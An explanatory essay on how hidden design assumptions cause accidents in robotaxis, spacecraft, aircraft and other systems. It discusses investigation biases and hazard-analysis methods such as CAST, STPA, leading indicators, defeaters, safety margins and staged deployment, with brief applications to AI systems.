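Investigators know the outcome of the events they study, which can make that outcome seem more likely than it did beforehand. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each possible outcome had been. People who were not told the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34% and a Gurkha victory 21%. Those told that the British had won gave a British victory 57%, and those told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38%. In a second experiment Fischhoff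 asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but knowing it still affected their answers. An investigator therefore cannot remove the bias just by deciding to ignore the outcome.

Conversely, people defending a design are tempted to treat an accident as too unusual to foresee. According to Koopman, Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". It may be unreasonable to expect engineers to foresee a Nissan throwing a pedestrian into the next lane, but a person can end up under a car in many ways, and engineers could have asked how the car checks for this without imagining any particular one. Exponent says that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

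A company could test how obvious a hazard was by giving its old design documents to outside engineers who have not heard about the accident. If eight out of ten question the pull-over rule, the hazard was probably foreseeable. If none does, blaming the designers is much harder to justify.

Investigators also have to decide when to stop asking why. Leveson says they tend to stop at a cause that is familiar, breaks a standard, has a known cure or is politically acceptable. After American fighters shot down American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, the official report included the helicopter pilots' failure to switch to the required radio frequency in its chain of events. An independent account added that their commander had exempted helicopters from that rule to reduce another danger. *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System* (Wong, 2021) describes a similar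 problem in healthcare, where in-depth analyses often focus on the errors of front-line staff.

CAST also has a bias, because it directs investigators to missing feedback and poor coordination, and almost any organisation has some of both. Investigators can test whether such a flaw mattered by asking if the accident would still have happened without it. Better communication between Cruise's remote staff and its crisis team, for example, would have improved what the company told regulators that day but would not have prevented the dragging.

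Many public reports contain too little detail to analyse by any method. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on the Cruise recall lists the cause as "NR". The agency closed its own investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations. Its closing paper relies on Cruise's description of the defect.

The two outside reports are much more detailed, but Cruise paid for them. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel represented both GM and Cruise, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Their admissions, such as the one about the alert human driver, are therefore more credible than their excuses.

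### Why incident counts need a denominator

An investigation starts from a case in which an assumption failed. It rarely counts the cases in which the same assumption held, so it usually cannot show how often the assumption fails. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation of Cruise, covers 2,759 reports about how Cruise's cars avoided pedestrians or behaved after collisions. Cruise classed 1,113 of these as conflicts with a pedestrian. Five of the conflicts involved a collision with the pedestrian, and three of those collisions caused injuries. The paper does not give the miles driven or the number of pedestrians passed, so readers cannot calculate a rate.

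The right denominator also depends on the question. Cruise estimated that its collision software could contribute to a crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at that low rate, a fleet that drove Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have about 3 to 27 such crashes.

Most of those miles would not test the assumption about where a person is after an impact, because the car would not hit anyone. Suppose that only one of the five pedestrian collisions, the one on 2 October, exposed the fault. One failure in five collisions is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.5% to 72%, so the assumption may have been quite unreliable in the only situation where it mattered.

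Miles are a reasonable denominator for comparing the overall safety of automated and human drivers. Waymo got its figure of 95% fewer serious crashes by dividing its crashes by its driverless miles and doing the same for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes must be counted the same way for both groups. NHTSA has estimated that police records miss about 32% of injury crashes, so if human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, the records show only about 68. An automated fleet with 80 over the same distance would then look worse than human drivers when it is actually better. Waymo adjusts its injury benchmark for this underreporting.

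Outsiders can check Waymo's crash count against the reports it must file with NHTSA, but they depend largely on the company for its mileage. The insurer Swiss Re provided a partly independent check in 2024, using liability claims instead of crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had two bodily injury claims, 92% fewer than the roughly 26 expected for human drivers. Two is such a small number that chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 72% to 99%. Waymo employees co-wrote the study, and both claims were still open, but a company has less influence over other people's decisions to file claims than over its own classification of crashes.

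A study without mileage can easily mislead. In 2024 Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding of the University of Central Florida compared crashes of several companies' automated vehicles with crashes of human-driven ones. The odds of a crash involving an automated vehicle were 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk. Some news reports took this to mean that such vehicles are five times as dangerous at those hours. But suppose an automated fleet drives 10% of its miles then and human drivers only 2%, and that each group's risk per mile is the same all day. The odds ratio would be

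(0.10 / 0.90) / (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 5.4

with no extra danger at dusk. The study may have found a real weakness in low light, but it takes mileage by time of day to tell.

A low overall crash rate doesn't show that any particular assumption is correct. Waymo's cars can crash much less often than human drivers and still handle floods badly, because floods account for a tiny share of their miles. A regulator therefore needs incident investigations, which can expose a faulty assumption, as well as crash rates, which measure overall safety.

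### Do lessons from aircraft and spacecraft carry over to AI?

Much of the best evidence about hidden assumptions comes from aircraft and spacecraft, where investigators have recovered wreckage, read the code and published long reports. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes CAST for serious incidents involving advanced AI, pointing out that investigators have used it on the Boeing 737 MAX, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and even the 2008 financial crisis. The argument for learning from the older cases needs several similarities, and some are much stronger than others:

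| Similarity needed | Where it holds | Where it is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| The system infers the state of the world from limited signals | Mars Polar Lander and the Cruise car both misread a physical contact | A chatbot has text instead of physical sensors |
| Developers reuse parts in new conditions | Ariane 5's alignment routine; a general model in a new robot | Buyers of a general model may not know its training data |
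| People act as backup | Pilots on the 737 MAX; doctors using a risk score | A reviewer may have too many outputs to check |
| Investigators can inspect the rule that failed | Cruise's response to a side impact | Cruise's learned prediction of pedestrians |
| The system stays the same long enough to study | An aircraft type in service for years | A model that its maker replaces within weeks |

The first three similarities are good reasons to ask the same questions about AI systems. A robotaxi company can learn from Mars Polar Lander to check a contact signal against other evidence, even though a robotaxi and a spacecraft have almost nothing else in common. But the company cannot use spacecraft failure rates to estimate how often its own vehicles will fail.

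The most serious difference is in what investigators can inspect. Exponent could explain why the car pulled over because engineers had written rules linking each impact type to a response. It could also report that the car predicted the woman would clear its lane, but that prediction came from a neural network, which has no line of code giving the reason.

Investigators can partly make up for this with experiments. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) treat a car's neural controller as a black box and rerun a crash in simulation with different obstacles present. A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track. A necessary explanation is a smallest set whose removal from the full scene prevents the crash.

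In the example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash. Removing only obstacle 3 does not prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough, but removing both 1 and 3 does. An investigator who stopped at the first explanation could recommend a fix that leaves obstacles 1, 5 and 6 in place. This kind of incomplete fix is one possible reason Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after an update.

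The method has limits. Preventing one crash in this sense may still leave the car hitting something else, and the method depends on the simulator reproducing the real car's behaviour. The result is a list of obstacles, so somebody still has to work out the general assumption behind the list.

Sometimes the assumption lies outside the network and is quite easy to read. Walsh and Schulker applied CAST to a model that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict future insurance costs as a stand-in for medical need. Patients above the 97th percentile got a place automatically, and those between the 55th and 97th went to a doctor for evaluation. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, because some groups use less care than they need and so cost less.

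The assumption that cost is a measure of need was in the choice of label, as with the first Epic sepsis model, so no one had to interpret the model's parameters to find it. The CAST analysis also found that administrators and engineers received no feedback on how well the model worked in use, and that doctors might trust it too much or share its bias. It recommended predicting a more direct measure of health, such as the number of active chronic conditions.

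Frequent updates create a different problem, because investigators may be studying a system that no longer exists. Cruise had installed its remedy in its test fleet by 2 November 2023, almost six weeks before Exponent finished its report. This improves safety if the remedy works, and aircraft makers can rarely change a fleet so quickly. But investigators need the exact software, parameters and map from that night to reproduce the crash. Koopman found no mention of a systematic plan for preserving such evidence beyond downloading the car's data.

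*AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified records for systems made of many AI agents. Investigators could use these records both for a blame-free analysis like CAST and to decide who is liable. Combining the two purposes is risky, because engineers may be less open in a record that a court can use against them. But a record that serves both purposes is probably still better than no record, since nobody can reconstruct an agent's decision once its maker has replaced the model and deleted the inputs.

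## Finding assumptions early and limiting the harm from the rest

After an accident, an investigator asks what would have had to be true for the machine's behaviour to be safe. Engineers can ask the same question beforehand, and several methods help them do it systematically. No method finds every assumption, so engineers also need ways to limit the harm from the false ones they miss.

### Hazard analysis by unsafe control actions

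System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the counterpart of CAST for systems that have not yet failed. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, draws the control structure, and then goes through every command that each controller can give. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, gives four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For a computer that opens the doors of a train, they might look like this:

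| How the command is unsafe | Example for "open the doors" |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The train has stopped with a fire on board, but the doors stay shut |
| It comes when it should not | The doors open while the train is moving |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The doors open before the computer has worked out which side the platform is on |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The doors stop half open, and a wheelchair user cannot get out |

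The analyst then looks for ways each of these could happen. For example, the computer may open the doors of a moving train because it uses wheel speed to detect movement. If the train brakes on wet leaves, the wheels can lock and slide, and their speed sensors then read zero. The design relies on the assumption that a train has stopped if its wheels have stopped. The doors can open this way without any part breaking, so an engineer who only asks how each part might fail could easily miss the problem.

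STPA still depends on the analyst's diagram. If the diagram leaves out passengers who can pull an emergency handle, the analyst will not consider what happens when one pulls it at the wrong moment.

### Leading indicators

Once engineers have written down an assumption, somebody can watch for signs that it is failing. Leveson calls such a sign a leading indicator, and borrows part of the method from planning work that the research organisation RAND did for the US Army. Each indicator lists the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it no longer holds. Somebody also has to be responsible for the check.

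Leveson's main example is TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers assumed that commercial aircraft fly at up to 600 knots, so two could approach each other at up to 1,200 knots. They also assumed at most 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, and expected this limit to hold until 2010. Faster aircraft or busier skies could make these assumptions false without any change to TCAS.

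In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. TCAS had told one crew to climb, but the crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Leveson identifies three assumptions that failed. The last column shows indicators that somebody could have set up:

| Assumption | What Leveson reports | Possible check and response |
|---|---|---|
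| Two controllers are on duty | This had not been true at night for a while | Inspect night rosters monthly, and add staff or reduce traffic |
| Airlines train pilots to obey TCAS if a controller disagrees | The airline had not done so for a long time | Audit the training yearly, and retrain crews |
| Pilots obey TCAS in such a conflict | Nobody had checked | Review flight data after every TCAS instruction, and find out why any crew did not follow it |

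An organisation cannot monitor every assumption, so it has to choose which ones to watch. Leveson recommends identifying the assumptions that could plausibly fail during the system's life and ranking them by how bad the result would be. Leveson advises against choosing by estimated probability, because such estimates are often badly wrong. Boeing's 787, for instance, had two battery incidents in its first 52,000 flight hours, although the estimate had been one in 10 million flight hours.

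Leveson's experience suggests that the list of assumptions can stay manageable, even though almost any assumption could fail. An early version of the approach produced a list of 250 risks for part of NASA's Space Shuttle management, but most of them did not need continual checking. NASA had been collecting 600 measurements a month before it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, and none of them helped to predict the loss.

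An indicator is useless if nobody acts on it. Two years before the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, an audit recorded most of the practices that led directly to the accident, but the company did not make sure they were corrected. Leveson recommends deciding on the response before the indicator appears, because people tend to explain away bad news. She also suggests giving the job to people outside the project, who are under less pressure to keep it on schedule.

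### Questions that nobody thought to ask

Harel and colleagues propose three ways to find assumptions that nobody has listed. In one, reviewers compare the system's documents, from program code to sales brochures, with textbooks, standards and accounts of famous failures. They then look more closely at any topic that appears in only one of the two collections.

Reviewers can also generate questions from the structure of a design. For any two states that a diagram treats as separate, they can ask whether both could be true at once. Asking this about "train moving" and "wheels stopped" reveals the case of the sliding train. But a design with 1,000 states has 499,500 pairs, so reviewers or their tools have to sample the pairs or pick out suspicious ones.

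The last method is to search old explanations, such as trouble reports that staff closed because "everything worked as expected". If a user complained about behaviour that the designers considered correct, they were probably assuming different things.

Harel and colleagues tried parts of this with ChatGPT. When they asked it for the assumptions behind the usual formulas for a pendulum, it listed 13, including the absence of friction. It left out that the pivot stays still and that the pendulum swings in a single plane, but answered correctly when they asked about each directly. They propose adding both questions to future reviews of any system.

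These were a few informal trials with a 2023 model. They did not measure how many assumptions the methods find in a real project, and current models would probably do much better.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason why a step in a safety case might be wrong. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) compares the search for defeaters with the search for hazards, and describes two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence does not justify the claim, and a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Suppose a safety case claims that a train's doors never open while it is moving, and cites 10,000 faultless test stops. If every test took place on dry rails, that is an undercutting defeater, because the claim also covers wet rails. A record of one train's doors opening at walking pace is a rebutting defeater.

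Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to judge evidence by how well it separates a claim from its opposite. One measure they recommend is

(P(e given c) − P(e given not c)) / (P(e given c) + P(e given not c))

where c is the claim and e is the evidence. Strong evidence scores close to 1 and worthless evidence close to 0. If the only danger is on slippery rails, tests on dry rails will go well whether or not the doors are safe. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, the score is 0.005. If unsafe doors would pass a series of tests on greased rails only 10% of the time, those tests score 0.82. Bloomfield and Rushby think rough judgements such as "low" and "high" are usually enough, and the dry-rail tests would clearly count as weak on that scale too.

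They also want each step in the argument to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. A safety case that deals with hazards one by one then needs a further claim, supported by its own evidence, that the list of hazards is complete. Like Jackson's demand for entailment, this makes an unstated assumption explicit, but it does not identify any hazard missing from the list.

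In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) describe how to handle a defeater, which is a doubt about a safety case's argument. It may start as something as vague as "I think there's something missing here", attached to one step. That step and everything that depends on it count as unsupported until somebody investigates. The investigator may refute the defeater, sometimes with a second defeater aimed at the first. If the defeater is sound, the developers have to change the argument or the system, or accept the problem as a residual risk if it is small enough. A record of the defeater stays in the safety case to help the next person who has the same doubt.

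*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a template for that record, with entries for underlying assumptions, triggering events, monitoring and remaining risk. A completed card contains much of the information needed for a leading indicator. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds that developers need a quick way to investigate defeaters that emerge after deployment, starting with the most significant.

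In this research, methods for recording defeaters are better developed than methods for finding them. Bloomfield and colleagues defer the systematic search for defeaters to a separate document. Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, describe the search as unstructured and offer seven broad categories as a start. AI models can write many defeaters, but people then have to decide which ones matter. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reports little agreement between two safety experts about the quality of a set of AI-written defeaters.

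### Evidence that hazard analyses work

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with two older methods, fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, analysts ask how each part of a system can fail. The experiment had 21 students in three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and TCAS.

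| Method | Share of safety requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA did better on both measures, but the students spent longer on it. Per hour of work, its share of the requirements was only about 10% higher than FMEA's.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which usually means the share of all correct answers that a method finds. But the three figures add up to exactly 100%, so they appear to be each method's share of a combined total. They can't measure how much each method missed, because that total would leave out any danger that all the groups overlooked. Most of the students also had little experience of safety analysis. The experiment is reasonable evidence that STPA leads beginners to find more requirements, but weak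 evidence about what professionals would find.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a case study in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes. Leveson's team found hazards that the aviation industry's recommended process had omitted, especially ones involving software and people. This fits STPA's purpose, but Leveson, who led the comparison, developed the method.

Leading indicators have had a small field trial. Leveson reports that Ioannis Dokas and colleagues used an extension of STPA at a drinking-water plant and identified 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant. Managers and staff thought 14 important enough to adopt. The result is encouraging, but it measures what the staff found useful. Nobody yet knows whether the signs prevent accidents, and Leveson acknowledges that the approach needs more careful evaluation.

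The chemical industry has much longer experience with hazard analysis, which American law has required for many dangerous processes since the early 1990s. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (2009), which draws on investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board, finds that companies keep misapplying the techniques, leaving hazards "either undetected or unappreciated". A better search would help only with the undetected hazards. AIChE, an American institute for chemical engineers, lists both poor hazard identification and failure to follow up on an analysis's recommendations among ten common mistakes.

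*Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (2017) reports consultants' estimate that most analyses cover less than 10% of the hazards of start-up, shutdown and maintenance on running equipment. Any such percentage depends on whose list of hazards counts as complete. A more useful study would take a series of accidents and check whether each plant's last hazard analysis before the accident had included the hazard. Good figures of that kind are hard to find, so it is unclear how often a careful analysis misses the condition that later causes an accident.

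### Edge cases written by AI

Engineers can also look for bad assumptions by testing a system on edge cases, rare situations at the limits of what it is supposed to handle. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, used AI agents to write these cases. They tested a simulated lidar-equipped robot that had to visit numbered tiles in a round room without hitting obstacles. One language model wrote room layouts and another criticised them. A program then ran each layout in the simulator. If the robot did badly, the program asked for similar layouts; otherwise, it asked for different ones.

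The agents and two random generators each produced 512 layouts, and the robot attempted every layout 50 times. It succeeded in 82.0% of runs on random layouts with 1 to 10 obstacles, and in 79.6% on random layouts with 5 to 10. It succeeded less often and hit more obstacles on the agents' layouts. On one of these, which had obstacles packed around the starting point, it collided 89 times over the 50 runs. The agents also wrote a short description of each layout, which helped to show what the difficult ones had in common.

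The comparison may exaggerate the agents' skill. They usually chose 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum of each, so some of the difficulty probably came from crowding. Random layouts with the same numbers would have been a fairer test. Some of the agents' layouts broke the rules with more than 10 obstacles, so the robot may have failed in rooms it was never meant to handle. The agents also covered a narrower range of layouts than the random generators, and the researchers recommend using both.

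The layouts differed in the position, size and number of static obstacles and tiles. This kind of search can find dangerous combinations of conditions that the simulator includes, but it will not reveal that the floor is sometimes wet or that people walk through the room. An AI agent could suggest such conditions in words, and engineers would then have to add them to the simulator.

### Safety margins

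The simplest protection against an unknown condition is to build in more capacity than the calculations require. Or's warehouse robot, for example, kept a clear distance of 0.95 metres, which included a margin of 0.2 metres. If worn brakes reduce its deceleration from 1.6 to 1.2 metres per second squared, it needs

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.2) = 0.9 metres

to stop, and the margin saves it even if nobody thought about wear. At 1.0 metre per second squared it needs 1.02 metres, and the margin is too small.

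A margin therefore works even if nobody has identified the cause, as long as the unknown condition changes a quantity that has a margin and the change stays within it. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, which would have exceeded a twofold margin. A wider gap ahead does not help a robot that does not detect the pallet.

Engineers can also plan for the margin to fail. The sea wall at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan could withstand the waves that its designers thought likely. A higher wall would have provided a larger margin. Leveson suggests designing the plant to keep some power even if water gets over the wall, which would help against a wave of almost any height.

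### From an assumption to a run-time check

A system can check some assumptions while running. In their review of detectors of unfamiliar input, Hodge and colleagues say monitoring should show whether design-time assumptions still hold. Developers should also decide in advance what the system does immediately after an alert, and how they will assess its impact and correct the problem.

The train doors provide a simple example. The assumption "if the wheels have stopped, the train has stopped" is not directly checkable with wheel sensors, but engineers can check one of its consequences. If the brakes can slow the train by at most 1.5 metres per second squared, wheels that slow down faster than that must be sliding. The rule could be:

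*If wheel speed falls by more than 1.5 metres per second in any second, keep the doors locked until another sensor confirms that the train has stopped.*

Suppose the train is travelling at 20 metres per second when its wheels lock, and their speed falls to zero within a second. The rule detects this easily. But on a slippery rail the wheels might slow by 1.4 metres per second squared while the train slows by only 0.5. The wheels then stop after 14.3 seconds, when the train is still moving at

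20 − 0.5 × 14.3 ≈ 12.9 metres per second

or about 46 km/h. The check raises no alarm, and the doors can open.

Adding satellite positioning would catch the slow slide, except perhaps in a tunnel. No version of this check would detect that the train had stopped beside a bridge parapet instead of a platform, because that involves a different assumption. A run-time check covers only an assumption that somebody has stated, and usually only some of the ways it can fail.

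### The regress

Every check and fallback brings assumptions of its own. Keeping train doors locked is safe only if nobody urgently needs to get out. An emergency handle lets passengers out, but it relies on them finding it in smoke and not pulling it while the train is moving. Engineers can add a lock that disables the handle above a certain speed, but the lock depends on wheel sensors that may give the wrong speed.

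Safeguards in real systems have the same problem. Pilots can use a self-test to check that TCAS is working, but Leveson notes that using it in flight switches off collision protection for up to 20 seconds. The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which was supposed to seal the well in an emergency, had redundant controls with a common-cause failure. Stopping is a common fallback for vehicles, but whether it is safe depends on where they stop and how many stop, as the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco's power cut showed. The Cruise car dragged a woman along the road while attempting another fallback, pulling over after a collision.

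Tools for finding assumptions are no exception. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses a language model for hazard analysis. The dangers it identifies include a report being emailed with unresolved errors and someone tampering with the system description to steer the result.

A fallback can be much simpler than the system it protects and so rest on fewer assumptions. If normal driving depends on 200 independent assumptions, each of which holds on 99.9% of trips, all of them hold on about 82% of trips. For a fallback with five such assumptions, the figure is 99.5%. Engineers can also examine five assumptions much more thoroughly than 200.

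However, a fallback runs only when something has already gone wrong, and the same condition may affect the fallback too. Suppose a car meets a condition it cannot handle on one trip in 1,000, and its fallback would fail on one ordinary trip in 10,000. If the failures were independent, both would occur on one trip in 10 million. But if a tenth of the conditions the car cannot handle also make the fallback fail, both fail on one trip in 10,000. The fallback then reduces the danger by a factor of ten instead of 10,000. That is still well worth having, but a designer who expected a factor of 10,000 might remove other protections.

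A simple fallback can also depend on one bad assumption. Each of Ariane 5's inertial units would shut down after an error, which was safe only if the other unit was working.

So the reply is right that simplicity helps, mainly because engineers can state and test a short list of assumptions. They should test these assumptions in the conditions that would trigger the fallback, such as a slippery rail or a city-wide power cut. The regress never ends in certainty, but engineers can reasonably stop when few assumptions remain, they have tested each one, and no single likely condition would defeat both the system and its fallback.

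### Releasing a system in stages

Some false assumptions will get past all of this. Staged deployment limits the damage by starting with a few machines in easy conditions and adding more only if things go well. The company needs to write a rule for stopping before the first stage. Leveson's advice to settle the response in advance applies here too, because managers who have already announced an expansion have a strong reason to call the first accident a fluke.

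It is harder to choose a good rule than it seems. Suppose a company is aiming for at most one serious incident per million miles, and will stop if a stage produces two:

| Length of stage | Chance of stopping a system that just meets the target | Chance of stopping a system ten times worse |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 0.5% | 26% |
| 500,000 miles | 9% | 96% |

The shorter stage would usually let the bad system through, while the longer one would nearly always catch it, typically after two incidents. A fleet driving 2 million miles a week with the same fault would have about 20 incidents in the first week. These figures assume that incidents are independent. A storm that affects several cars would violate that assumption and could trigger the rule by itself.

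A single incident that contradicts a stated assumption can be reason enough to stop operating, because every machine with the same software relies on that assumption. A company should therefore not rely on incident counts alone. If it can tell which places or conditions are affected, it may only need to stop operating in those.

Stages can also miss problems for reasons unrelated to their length. A summer trial will not include school buses or snow. The remote staff may cope with a hundred cars but be overloaded by a thousand. Each stage therefore needs its own review of which assumptions the expansion will change. Leveson calls these planned review points signposts.

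### The dispute over learning in use

Supporters of early deployment argue that some conditions appear only in use. Test programmes are often too short to include very rare events, and engineers cannot simulate something that nobody has imagined. Supporters also argue that if a new car would cause half as many deaths as human drivers, each year of delay leads to deaths that the car would have prevented. They conclude that a company can never make its system safe enough if it refuses to learn from public use.

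The main objection is that the company and its customers choose the risk, while other people bear part of it. A robotaxi passenger can decline the ride, but Elaine Herzberg had no say in whether Uber tested its software on her road. Medical researchers normally have to ask for consent, but nobody can ask every pedestrian in a city. The risk also falls on the places where testing starts, while people everywhere benefit from what the company learns.

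Supporters can answer that ordinary drivers also endanger people who never agreed to it, and that society lets learners practise on public roads. That is fair, but a learner's mistakes affect only the car they are driving, whereas a software fault can affect thousands of cars at once. Supporters can also say that pedestrians benefit if the new cars hit fewer of them. That would be a strong answer if somebody had already shown that the cars are safer, but nobody has at the start of deployment, and one reason for deploying them is to produce that evidence.

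Fewer conditions than it may seem can be discovered only through use. Ground tests or simulations would have exposed the faults in Schiaparelli, Ariane 5 and ispace's first lander. A company that has skipped such tests can't excuse itself by arguing that use was the only way to learn. That argument is stronger, though still open to dispute, for a condition like the joined-up cracks in the Aloha Airlines fuselage.

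Consent from a public authority is a partial substitute for asking everyone. A regulator can set limits, require a company to report incidents and stop all or part of a service. In November 2026, for example, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. But these powers protect people only if the regulator has enough information and is willing to act. The NTSB listed Arizona's weak oversight among the factors in Herzberg's death.

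The objection is therefore strongest against large releases and against companies that keep what they learn to themselves. A small release is much easier to defend if it follows thorough testing, has a stopping rule that outsiders can enforce, and comes with compensation for anyone it injures. It still exposes some people to a risk they did not choose, and they may reasonably object even if the expected number of injuries is very low.
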